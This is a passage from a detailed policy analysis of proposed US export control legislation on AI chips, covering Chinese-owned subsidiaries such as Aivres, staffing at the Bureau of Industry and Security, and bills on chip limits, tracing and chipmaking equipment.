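The best-known case is Inspur, a Chinese company described by Freifeld and Nellis in March 2023 as the world's third-largest supplier of data centre servers. BIS had just put Inspur Group on the Entity List, alleging that it had acquired American goods to support China's military modernisation. American suppliers were unsure whether they also had to stop selling to its subsidiaries.

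Inspur renamed its California subsidiary Aivres after the listing. Aivres kept the same offices and workforce, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. In March 2025 BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, according to Fidelity's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, but it did not list Aivres.

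Aivres builds servers with Nvidia chips. In September 2026, Asia Times reported the *Times*'s finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. This included more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its customers included Megaspeed and Aolani, which operate in Malaysia and provide AI cloud services to Chinese firms such as Alibaba, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *CBS* (2026).

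At the price Epoch AI used in its smuggling estimate, $3 billion would buy the equivalent of about 170,000 H100 chips. That is about a sixth of ChinaTalk's central estimate of all the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. One American subsidiary may have supplied a substantial part of the total, although some of the servers may not have been for Chinese customers.

The *Wall Street Journal* traced how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which sold 32 server racks containing them to an Indonesian company. Export control lawyers told the *Journal* that the arrangement complied with the rules then in force, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

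Accounts differ on whether other Aivres servers ended up in China itself. IANS says that the exports went on to China from Southeast Asia. Asia Times reports that the *Times* found they served Chinese customers, which they could do from data centres abroad. Nvidia told the *Times* that it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help ensure sales comply with the rules.

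### Whether a 50 percent threshold would catch Aivres

Whether Aivres counts as an affiliate under S. 5381 depends on which account of its ownership is correct. Asia Times sets out three:

| Account | Share that listed companies hold | Affiliate under S. 5381? |
|---|---|---|
| An Inspur unit's interim report, August 2023: the unit owns all of Aivres | 100 percent, if the unit is itself listed | Yes |
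| *Wall Street Journal*, November 2025: Inspur holds a 33 percent stake | 33 percent | No, unless other listed companies hold at least 17 percent |
| Chinese commentators, 2026: China Greatwall, a state-owned technology group, has full control | None, if neither BIS list includes China Greatwall | No |

The commentators cited no official announcement for the claim about China Greatwall, which Asia Times says is not on the Entity List. The *Journal*'s figure is better evidence, and if it is right, the review's questions about affiliates would not cover Aivres. The Inspur unit's annual report for 2023, published in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres. Investigators could still find a larger stake held through intermediate companies. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) calls Aivres an Inspur subsidiary but gives no percentage.

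Miller's original bill would have had the same weakness. A 33 percent stake would not have made Aivres a foreign person, so BIS still could not have listed it. A company can also sell shares to get below a published threshold while keeping influence through loans, supply contracts or the choice of managers. A test of control would be harder to avoid than a test of ownership, because officials could consider whether two companies share offices, staff and customers. But it would be less predictable for sellers, who can look up a shareholding more easily than they can judge who runs a business.

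Because the bill starts from the two lists, it would miss some Chinese-owned companies, such as RiCloud AI. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two Californian customers of Nvidia, Aivres and RiCloud, had Chinese owners. RiCloud belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a company in Shenzhen. It recently agreed to lease $120 million of Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whisky company, almost 200 times that company's profit for the previous year, according to Deutscher. Kommersant notes that the American authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation.

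If neither list includes Yuxing, RiCloud would not be an affiliate under S. 5381. The bill would still let BIS choose to examine RiCloud under the questions about technology that foreign adversaries control, which apply whether or not a company's parent is listed.

### What BIS has already restricted

In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on licences for selling advanced chips to companies whose ultimate parents are in China or certain other countries, wherever the companies themselves are. Asia Times describes these as export licences, so a sale within California presumably wouldn't need one. CBS reported six months later that Nvidia was still selling to Aivres and RiCloud, which is consistent with that reading.

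The November 2026 rule does more to block Aivres's route to its customers. It requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule makes an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, but not for American exporters selling to anyone else. Aivres would therefore need a licence to supply a Malaysian cloud company, whoever owns Aivres.

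These measures make the subsidiary gap less urgent than it was when Husted and Warner introduced the bill, but they do not close it. A Chinese-owned company in California can still buy advanced chips, use them in the United States for many purposes, and export them to countries where no licence requirement applies. BIS could also relax the November rule in a later trade deal.

### Studying the gap or closing it now

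A study is most justified for ordinary goods, since many companies on the Entity List cannot receive even these without a licence. Applying the same restriction to their American subsidiaries could force a shop in Houston to investigate who owns its business customers before selling them a printer. It could also shut down businesses that employ Americans and have never handled sensitive technology. BIS does not appear to know how many such subsidiaries exist, so Congress would be imposing these burdens without knowing how much the restriction would achieve.

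Possible Chinese retaliation is another reason for caution. China agreed to the truce while BIS was suspending a rule about foreign affiliates, and it might treat new limits on companies inside the United States as a breach. It could retaliate against the Chinese subsidiaries of American firms or restrict rare earths again. A review is less risky because it changes nobody's rights, although a report that named particular companies could still cause a dispute.

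Advanced AI chips, by contrast, have few sellers and high prices, so checking the buyers' owners would cost little relative to each sale. The public evidence also shows that at least one company with ties to a listed parent has bought them in large quantities. During the 23 months that the *Times* examined, Aivres exported an average of about $240 million of technology a month. At that rate, it would export nearly $1 billion more during the 120 days that S. 5381 allows for the review and report. The November rule makes that rate unlikely to continue, but the figure gives an idea of how much a company could export during the wait.

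Sales to these subsidiaries could be restricted without a new export control law. The Treasury could impose full sanctions on a parent company, which would also block dealings with any American subsidiary in which it owns at least half. Such sanctions would cut Inspur off from far more than chips, but a 33 percent stake would again be too small for them to apply to the subsidiary. Nvidia could also stop selling to companies with Chinese owners. PC Gamer reported that a former assistant secretary of commerce told the *Journal* the government was leaving companies to do their own checks after it decided not to enforce a Biden-era rule on chip buyers.

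Congress could instead give BIS power over only domestic sales of advanced chips, and require a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. This would cover RiCloud, and it would cover Aivres whether Inspur or China Greatwall controlled it. The law would need to define control for cases where no shareholder has a majority. It would affect Chinese-owned companies with lawful uses for the chips, but BIS could license those sales.

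Even with this approach, officials could use the review to find out whether subsidiaries buy other sensitive goods, such as chipmaking equipment or design software, and whether those purchases justify wider controls. But S. 5381 provides only for the review, and BIS could satisfy the bill by saying that it intends to take no steps in the following year. If BIS instead asked for new legal powers in May 2027, Congress would have to pass a second bill, which might resemble the one Miller introduced in December 2025.

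## The BIS STRENGTH Act: hiring outside specialists

The other three bills would give BIS more work, such as estimating Chinese chip production, tracing the owners of American companies, and investigating older violations. In spring 2026 the agency had about a fifth fewer staff than in 2024. S. 5379 would let it hire up to 25 specialists without following the usual civil service procedures.

### Staff and workload

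BIS grew in the decade before those departures, but Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and reviews licence applications, did not. The table's figures come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Staff figures are funded posts in fiscal 2013 and 2024, and workload figures are for 2013 and 2023.

| | 2013 | 2023 or 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All BIS posts | 403 | 585 | +45% |
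| Export Administration posts | 217 | 218 | 0% |
| Enforcement posts | 171 | 247 | +44% |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Applications per Export Administration post | 114 | 174 | +52% |
| Checks on foreign buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |

More than half of the new posts went to the office that examines foreign technology in American supply chains. The same office would carry out the ADVERSARIES Act review.

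GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs or what skills they should have. The last bureau-wide assessment dates from 2016, and BIS stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. The Commerce Department agreed to GAO's recommendation that BIS write a new plan, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not intend to respond further.

By April 2026 BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 percent, according to federal personnel data in a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That implies about 430 remained. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. The supply chain office had lost about half of its roughly 85 people, which would make the 90-day review in the ADVERSARIES Act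 harder to finish. A person familiar with the agency told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked, and that BIS aimed to bring in 100 more staff by July.

Licensing has slowed too. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023, and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023 but had already reached 60 in 2024, before the Trump administration took office, so the recent departures cannot explain most of the increase. Output may also have fallen because the government shut down for 43 days in late 2025 and because companies submitted fewer applications, which Bloomberg's source said were down 15 percent from 2024.

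The official average probably understates the wait for companies with difficult cases, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. In its survey, 56 percent of companies said comparable applications used to take one to three months.

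BIS has expanded its work abroad, where its officers check whether buyers are using American goods as they promised. In fiscal 2025, it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, and officers at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of them. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each would have handled about 135 checks a year.

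Kessler gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee newer figures in July 2026 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He said BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad and asked for money to raise that number to 65. He also wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 posts to 669, saying its officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He requested $11.7 million and 38 posts for engineers and other technical experts in Export Administration.

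According to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026), these requests were part of a proposed budget of $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal 2027, up from the $235 million Congress provided for 2026. If Congress approved the 38 technical posts, BIS could fill them through ordinary hiring. S. 5379 would make hiring easier but provides no money for salaries.

### What the bill would allow

S. 5379 would let the head of BIS conduct an annual study of skills that the agency needs but has struggled to find through the civil service. The study is optional, but BIS could appoint only people with expertise it had identified in such a study, so it would have to do one before making its first appointment.

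For most federal jobs, an agency has to advertise the post, assess and rank the applicants, and choose from among the best. Eligible veterans receive extra points or a higher place in the ranking, and an agency needs a good reason to pass over one of them. The bill sets aside these rules (5 U.S.C. 3304 and 3309 to 3318), so BIS could approach a chip engineer directly and offer them a job.

The bill would keep the requirements for background investigations, job qualifications and compliance with ethics and conflict-of-interest law. It would also limit the new posts to people from outside the civil service, so an engineer already at BIS could not move into one for higher pay.

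BIS could employ no more than 25 of these specialists at a time, each for up to five years. Its power to appoint them would expire five years after enactment. Those already appointed could finish their terms, so the last specialists could stay until ten years after enactment.

The bill would cap basic pay at the maximum for senior-level federal posts, which in 2026 is $228,000 at agencies with a certified system for appraising senior staff and $209,600 elsewhere. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at $197,200, so the bill would add at most about $31,000 to basic pay for someone who could already get the top ordinary salary. Total pay, including bonuses, could not exceed the vice president's official salary of $292,300.

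The bill limits bonuses but does not create any, so BIS would have to rely on the recruitment and retention payments that federal agencies can already make. Senior engineers at leading chip companies can earn far more than the bill's maximum when their stock is included. The posts would probably appeal most to academics, engineers near the end of their careers, and people who want experience in government.

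BIS would have to report to four congressional committees within 180 days of enactment and every year after that. Each report would list the skill gaps, describe attempts to fill them from within the civil service, identify BIS's appointees and describe what difference they had made. It would also assess the agency's long-term staffing needs for export controls. The Commerce Department would have a legal duty to do part of what GAO recommended in 2025, and that duty could last longer than the benefit of any single appointment.

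### The House version

Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 7003 on 9 January 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 22 April, and Shreve has also offered the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Shreve Introduces Legislation To Protect Critical U.S. Technologies From China* (2026), Shreve stressed new threats, while Kamlager-Dove said that the loss of career technical experts over the previous year had significantly weakened the agency.

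The House bill as introduced has the same limits on numbers and pay. It differs from the Senate bill in three main ways:

- BIS could extend a specialist's five-year term by one year if this was necessary for national security or foreign policy.
- The bill does not mention ethics law. This should make little difference, because the specialists would be federal employees and the law would apply to them anyway.
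- The annual reports would not have to assess long-term staffing needs.

The Senate text contains a leftover reference from the House version. Its clause on when the hiring power ends refers to "any extension made under paragraph (2)" of the term limit, but the term limit in the released text has no second paragraph and allows no extension. The drafters apparently deleted the one-year extension but not the reference to it. The error does not let BIS extend a term, and Congress could fix it by removing the reference or restoring the extension.

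The House bill also has citation errors. Its 25-person limit cites the subsection on terms of service instead of the one on appointments, and the clause ending the hiring power cites the subsection on pay instead of the one on terms. Both citations would be correct in the numbering of a 2003 Defense Department law, which the drafters seem to have used as a model.

### The Defense Department's experience

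The 2003 law lets the Defense Department appoint "highly qualified experts" from outside the civil service for five years, with a possible sixth. It has the same limit on basic pay as S. 5379 but also allows additional payments. The department can employ up to 2,500 of these experts at once, a hundred times the BIS limit. It has employed far fewer, so permission to hire evidently does not ensure that an agency will find the people or the money.

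Pay limits and ethics rules can deter experienced people, as one use of the law showed. Retired generals and admirals had been advising the armed forces as "senior mentors", often as contractors who also worked for defence companies. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the department to employ them as highly qualified experts instead, which limited their pay and required them to disclose their financial interests. Many left rather than accept the new terms.

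The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, has had more success with a separate hiring power that dates from 1998. DARPA uses it to hire scientists and engineers for a few years to run research programmes. Congress created the power as an experiment, then expanded it and made it permanent. But fewer leading engineers may want to work at BIS, because they would be reviewing licence applications and drafting rules, while DARPA can offer them a research budget and a chance to start new projects.

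### How much 25 people could do

The importance of 25 posts depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Number | 25 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All funded BIS posts, fiscal 2024 | 585 | 4.3% |
| BIS staff in spring 2026 | About 430 | 5.8% |
| Posts requested for fiscal 2027 | 1,077 | 2.3% |
| Export Administration posts, fiscal 2024 | 218 | 11.5% |
| Net loss of staff since 2024 | 101 | 25% |

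Even if BIS filled every post, the specialists would replace only a quarter of the staff it had lost by April 2026. They could not clear the licensing backlog, because routine applications need an experienced licensing officer more than a chip designer. The backlog ran to thousands of applications in August 2025, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). The specialists could also do little about the shortage of investigators that Kessler described.

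A small group could still improve the technical rules a lot. Someone who had designed AI chips could have warned BIS in 2022 that Nvidia would easily get below the agency's first limits by slowing the connection between chips. Specialists could also estimate manufacturing yields for the China AI Power Report or testify about a product in a smuggling trial. Paying all 25 specialists $228,000 each would cost $5.7 million a year before benefits, about 2.4 percent of the agency's 2026 budget.

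Some of the weaknesses GAO found have little to do with expertise. Officials at the Departments of Defense and Energy told GAO that they could not easily see BIS's reports on the reliability of foreign buyers, because BIS kept them on a separate classified site. Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. Better computer systems and consultation would help more with these problems than hiring engineers.

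Congress could also get technical advice without hiring anyone. In June 2026 Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed new advisory committees on export controls for chips, AI, robotics and other technologies. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements and serve for three years, according to *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026). Members who still worked in industry would have more current knowledge than someone who had left it years earlier, but also a stronger interest in the outcome. Committee members would be less useful for daily licensing work, which needs people inside the agency who can read confidential applications.

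### Conflicts of interest and pay

Many of the people who know most about AI chips work for companies that BIS regulates. Specialists hired from those companies for five-year terms may expect to go back, which could give them a reason to make lenient decisions. Even an honest specialist might share the industry's assumptions about which sales are harmless.

Federal ethics law covers the most obvious conflicts of interest. Employees may not work on matters that affect their own financial interests, including shares, and must generally stay out of cases involving a former employer for a year. A specialist who had just left Nvidia would have to avoid its licence applications, although the agency could make an exception. Owning Nvidia shares could disqualify the specialist from writing a rule on chip performance, but the specialist could sell them, and the law offers a way to defer tax on the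 gain.

The restrictions on former employees are looser. They may never represent a company in a specific case they worked on, and those who were paid more than about $197,000 may not lobby their old agency for a year. Former employees may still advise a company privately on how BIS judges applications. Congress could lengthen the waiting period, but that would make recruitment harder, as the Pentagon's experience with its mentors suggests. BIS could reduce the problem by recruiting more from universities and national laboratories, though their staff may know less about commercial products.

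The pay could cause resentment too. A federal employee at grade 13, a common level for experienced specialists, starts at about $120,000 in Washington. An outsider could earn nearly twice as much for similar work without going through competitive hiring. Career staff could not apply for the new posts without first leaving the government, so the policy might encourage some of them to go. Supporters can reply that BIS must first identify a skill it cannot easily hire and then report what it did to find that skill within the civil service. BIS could also use existing retention payments for its own engineers, although it would need money for those payments.

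### Whether expertise is what limits enforcement

The most serious objection is that BIS often knows what it could do, but its leaders choose not to do it. Two letters from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, provide evidence for this.

On 23 July 2026 Warren used a provision of ECRA to demand BIS records about a gap in the rules for contract chipmakers, as the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) describes. In January 2025 BIS had told companies such as TSMC to presume that advanced chips needed a licence unless they completed certain checks. It wanted to prevent a repeat of Huawei's use of a front company to order chips from TSMC. But the presumption relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another Biden-era rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule. Warren argued that this left chipmakers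 free to supply unvetted buyers in third countries. Outside experts had already pointed out the gap, so BIS did not need new specialists to find it.

Warren asked for the records by 7 August, the day Husted and Warner introduced their bills. BIS's November rule on advanced chips came more than three months after that deadline.

In her second letter, dated 29 July (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 entries added in 2023. She also cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. If that report is right, officials had already identified the companies, and the delay was a policy choice.

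Kessler's role may also limit what specialists could achieve. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, although his predecessors rarely dealt with individual applications. Completing a technical review in two days instead of ten would save little time if the application then waited weeks for his approval. The person who gave Bloomberg the agency's side said closer control had not caused a backlog.

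Later reports support Warren's general argument. In November 2026, Robbins, Schmitz and Larson reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that the department had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. The same month, former officials alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

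This evidence is limited because Warren is a political opponent of the administration, her letters rely heavily on press reports, and a demand for records is not evidence of what they contain. BIS has also made some stricter decisions. It granted only 16 new licences to companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, while the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 over its whole term. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, although some of the largest cases, including the one against Cadence, had begun years earlier.

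Those figures, like Warren's, suggest that the priorities of BIS's leaders can change its results quickly, with or without 25 more specialists. But leaders still need expert staff to carry out some decisions, such as replacing a withdrawn rule. Kamlager-Dove has blamed the agency's problems partly on leaders who distrust and sideline its technical staff, and S. 5379 would leave those leaders in charge of the new posts. The head of BIS would choose which skills to hire for and whom to hire, and could leave all 25 posts empty, although the annual report to Congress would have to include that.

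## The bills that would restrict chip sales, and the annual defence bill

Three other bills would change what companies may sell to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit exports of AI chips, the Chip Security Act would make exported chips easier to trace, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines China needs to make its own chips. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put all three into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The reports of that agreement do not mention the Husted–Warner bills.

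### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, on 30 April with two more senators from each party. The bill would write limits on data centre chips into ECRA, so BIS could no longer set them alone. A "covered" chip would need a licence for export to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. BIS would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip, the more powerful category.

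The limits depend partly on a chip's age. A chip on the market before 2026 generally becomes restricted at a processing score of 21,000, the same figure as in the January rule. A newer chip becomes restricted at 4,800, or at a lower score if it packs enough processing power into a small area.

| Chip | Score | Present rule for China | S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,370 | Case-by-case review | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
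| H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case review | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| Hypothetical chip released in 2027 | 5,000 | Case-by-case review, if its memory is slow enough | Always refused |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Presumption of denial | Always refused |

The H20 falls just below the bill's processing limits, but its fast memory makes it a covered chip. The hypothetical chip would have less than a third of the H200's processing power, yet BIS could not license it. Nvidia has responded to each earlier rule by designing a new chip for China, but under S. 4456 it could sell China only pre-2026 models, which would fall further behind every year, or very weak new ones.

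Suppose the Chinese internet company from the earlier example applies again for 1,000 H200s. At least 30 days before approving the licence, BIS would have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. It would also have to certify that:

- the buyer has not helped the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber forces of a country of concern, and will not do so;
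- the sale will not harm the American defence industry or the supply of chips to American customers;
- the sale will not harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power;
- the sale will not harm national security.

The third certification could come close to a ban, because any sale adds to China's total computing power. Officials could call a sale of 1,000 chips negligible, since it would add less than 0.1 percent to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. They would have more difficulty saying that of 100,000 chips, which would add more than 5 percent. A seller might therefore split a large order into small ones, and the bill does not require officials to consider their combined effect.

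S. 4456 gives Congress notice of a sale but no special procedure for stopping it. To block the sale, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, which the president could veto.

The bill would also cancel existing licences for covered chips and make BIS refuse new ones until 14 days after the government sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". It sets no deadline for the strategy. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the Commerce Secretary submitted the strategy on 1 April, BIS could begin considering applications on 15 April and approve the first in mid-May.

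The strategy required by S. 4456 would have to estimate China's chip production in fiscal 2026 and 2027 and compare it with US and allied production. S. 5382, the China AI Power Report Act, would require similar figures in much more detail and for longer. But S. 4456 would give officials a much stronger reason to deliver them, since chip companies would press for the strategy because it would have to come before any sale.

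The bill would loosen the rules for friendly countries. American companies that BIS designated as trusted could send chips to their own data centres in many countries without the licences that existing regulations require. They would have to keep most of their computing power in the United States, check their customers and submit to annual audits or attestations. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of a trusted company.

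The bill would not close the gap that the ADVERSARIES Act addresses, because it does not cover sales within the United States.

The version prepared for the defence bill is milder than S. 4456. The ban on restricted chips has no end date in S. 4456, but would last 18 months in the defence bill version, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Banks's office. *Tech* (2026), a news report that the office reposted, says an earlier version set two years. Banks's summary lists certifications on American chip supply, existing rules on buyers and uses, and remote access by unauthorised users, but does not include the comparison of total computing power.

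An 18-month ban that began on 1 January 2027 would last until July 2028. It would change little at first, because Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial. It would mainly stop the president from offering the chips to Beijing in a trade deal. Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell chip.

### Tracing chips after export

The Chip Security Act is meant to prevent the diversion of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition of this mechanism, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including audits at the buyer's site. The department would choose among them.

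One possible method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place contacts the chip, which sends back a reply that only that chip could have signed. No signal can travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = reply time in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network can delay replies from nearby chips. A smuggler could also keep a chip offline, although officials could then ask the registered buyer to show it to them.

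Regular checks of either kind might have drawn attention earlier to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that had imported far more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Even a late warning would help investigators working against a five-year deadline by showing which chips were missing and who had last held them.

Rehman, who has no legal background, rightly criticises the audit option because the text requires "periodic" audits, not random or unannounced ones. A dealer could therefore borrow chips to fill the racks before an inspector arrived. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are longer than those in the May 2025 version. Commerce could act before the deadlines and order surprise visits, but the text would not require it to do either.

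Nvidia has begun to introduce its own tracking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia said at the end of November that foreign "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use software that can track processors for US government audits. This could make the act cheaper to carry out, but Nvidia could change a voluntary scheme, and its software would not cover chips from other makers such as AMD.

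Location checks would not reveal who is using a chip. The Blackwell chips in Jakarta that INF Tech used would pass, because they were where the seller said they were.

### The machines that make chips

The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. Faisal, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the bill would restrict the sale and servicing of such machines and give allied governments 150 days after the president signs it to align their controls with American ones.

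The bill relies on the US government's claim that it can regulate foreign products that depend on American technology, so it could restrict ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales even if the Dutch and Japanese governments do not act. The 150 days would give the allies a chance to write the restrictions themselves.

Chipmaking machines need frequent adjustment and spare parts, so an end to servicing could reduce output at factories that already have their equipment, whereas a ban on new sales affects only expansion. The negotiators softened the servicing provision so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The effect would depend on how often BIS granted permission.

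If it worked, the MATCH Act could do more than the other two bills to limit China's own chip production. The OVERWATCH Act would do nothing to slow SMIC or the Chinese memory makers that Huawei depends on. S. 5382 requires a list of factory machines, which would help officials apply the MATCH Act.

The financial cost would fall mostly on foreign companies such as ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. American equipment makers already face limits on sales to China and have long complained that foreign rivals take the business they lose. Allied governments may resent being told what their companies can sell. Companies that want to keep their Chinese customers would also have a reason to remove American parts from their machines.

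### Cloud access and whistleblowers

Congress has also been working on controls on remote access to chips. ECRA was written for goods, software and technology that move from place to place, but renting time on a chip in another country doesn't move the chip. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House by a large majority in January 2026, would let BIS control such access when it threatens national security. Sen. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backs adding a measure on Chinese use of overseas data centres to the defence bill.

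BIS already restricted some of this business by regulation in November. A law would give that rule a firmer legal basis if a cloud company challenged it in court. But a later administration could still drop the restriction in trade talks unless Congress made it mandatory, and the House bill would only allow BIS to impose one.

Warner's whistleblower bill with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has gone further than any of his four bills with Husted. The Senate passed it in May 2026, but the House still has to. The bill would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. A warehouse worker who saw servers being relabelled would then have a financial reason to tell BIS promptly, so the government would less often need the ten years that S. 5380 would provide.

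### How the chip bills reached the defence bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members often try to attach measures that might never get a vote on their own. Banks did this in 2025 with his GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. The Senate included the act in its defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the final text. Banks's office says the administration later put the act's main principles into the January 2026 rule on H200 sales.

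The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act in March. In April it took up a long list of export control bills, including three companions to Husted–Warner bills. By mid-July it had also approved the MATCH Act.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). At about the same time, House members were filing amendments to their own version. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists one from Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast and 36 other members that would have required licences for certain chips. Its sponsors included James Moylan, Max Miller and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, who had each also sponsored a House companion to one of the Husted–Warner bills and so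 evidently considered better enforcement compatible with tighter limits.

On 14 July news broke that all three chip bills would go into the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders negotiate and offer together. That afternoon Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because they objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate remained stalled, MeriTalk reported.

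The Senate had still not passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The full Senate had not voted on the chip provisions. Their inclusion depended on a private negotiation, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD pressed the administration to remove or weaken the provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). Warren asked Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not take part in talks with China. When Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Warren, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim held a news conference to pressure Trump. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) includes a picture of the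 event.

### The Nvidia affair

China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Huang announced his resignation on 12 November, after news of a relationship with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspect of being a Chinese spy. The suspicion is unproven. According to the article, members of Congress wanted to know whether the relationship had anything to do with controlled chips, and whether Nvidia's managers knew of any smuggling.

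The affair changed the politics of the chip bills, especially among Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that many of them signalled support for tighter controls. At the Senate Banking Committee on 19 November, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Kessler to testify together. Lutnick and Bessent had reportedly differed over chip exports.

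Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after his resignation. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December.

Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained the company had complied with export controls. Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight his earlier bill and asked why Huang now supported it. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

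The scandal made it harder for members of Congress to side publicly with Nvidia, whose opposition had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. It is not evidence that Huang's relationship led to smuggling, and most of the arguments for and against chip sales have not changed.

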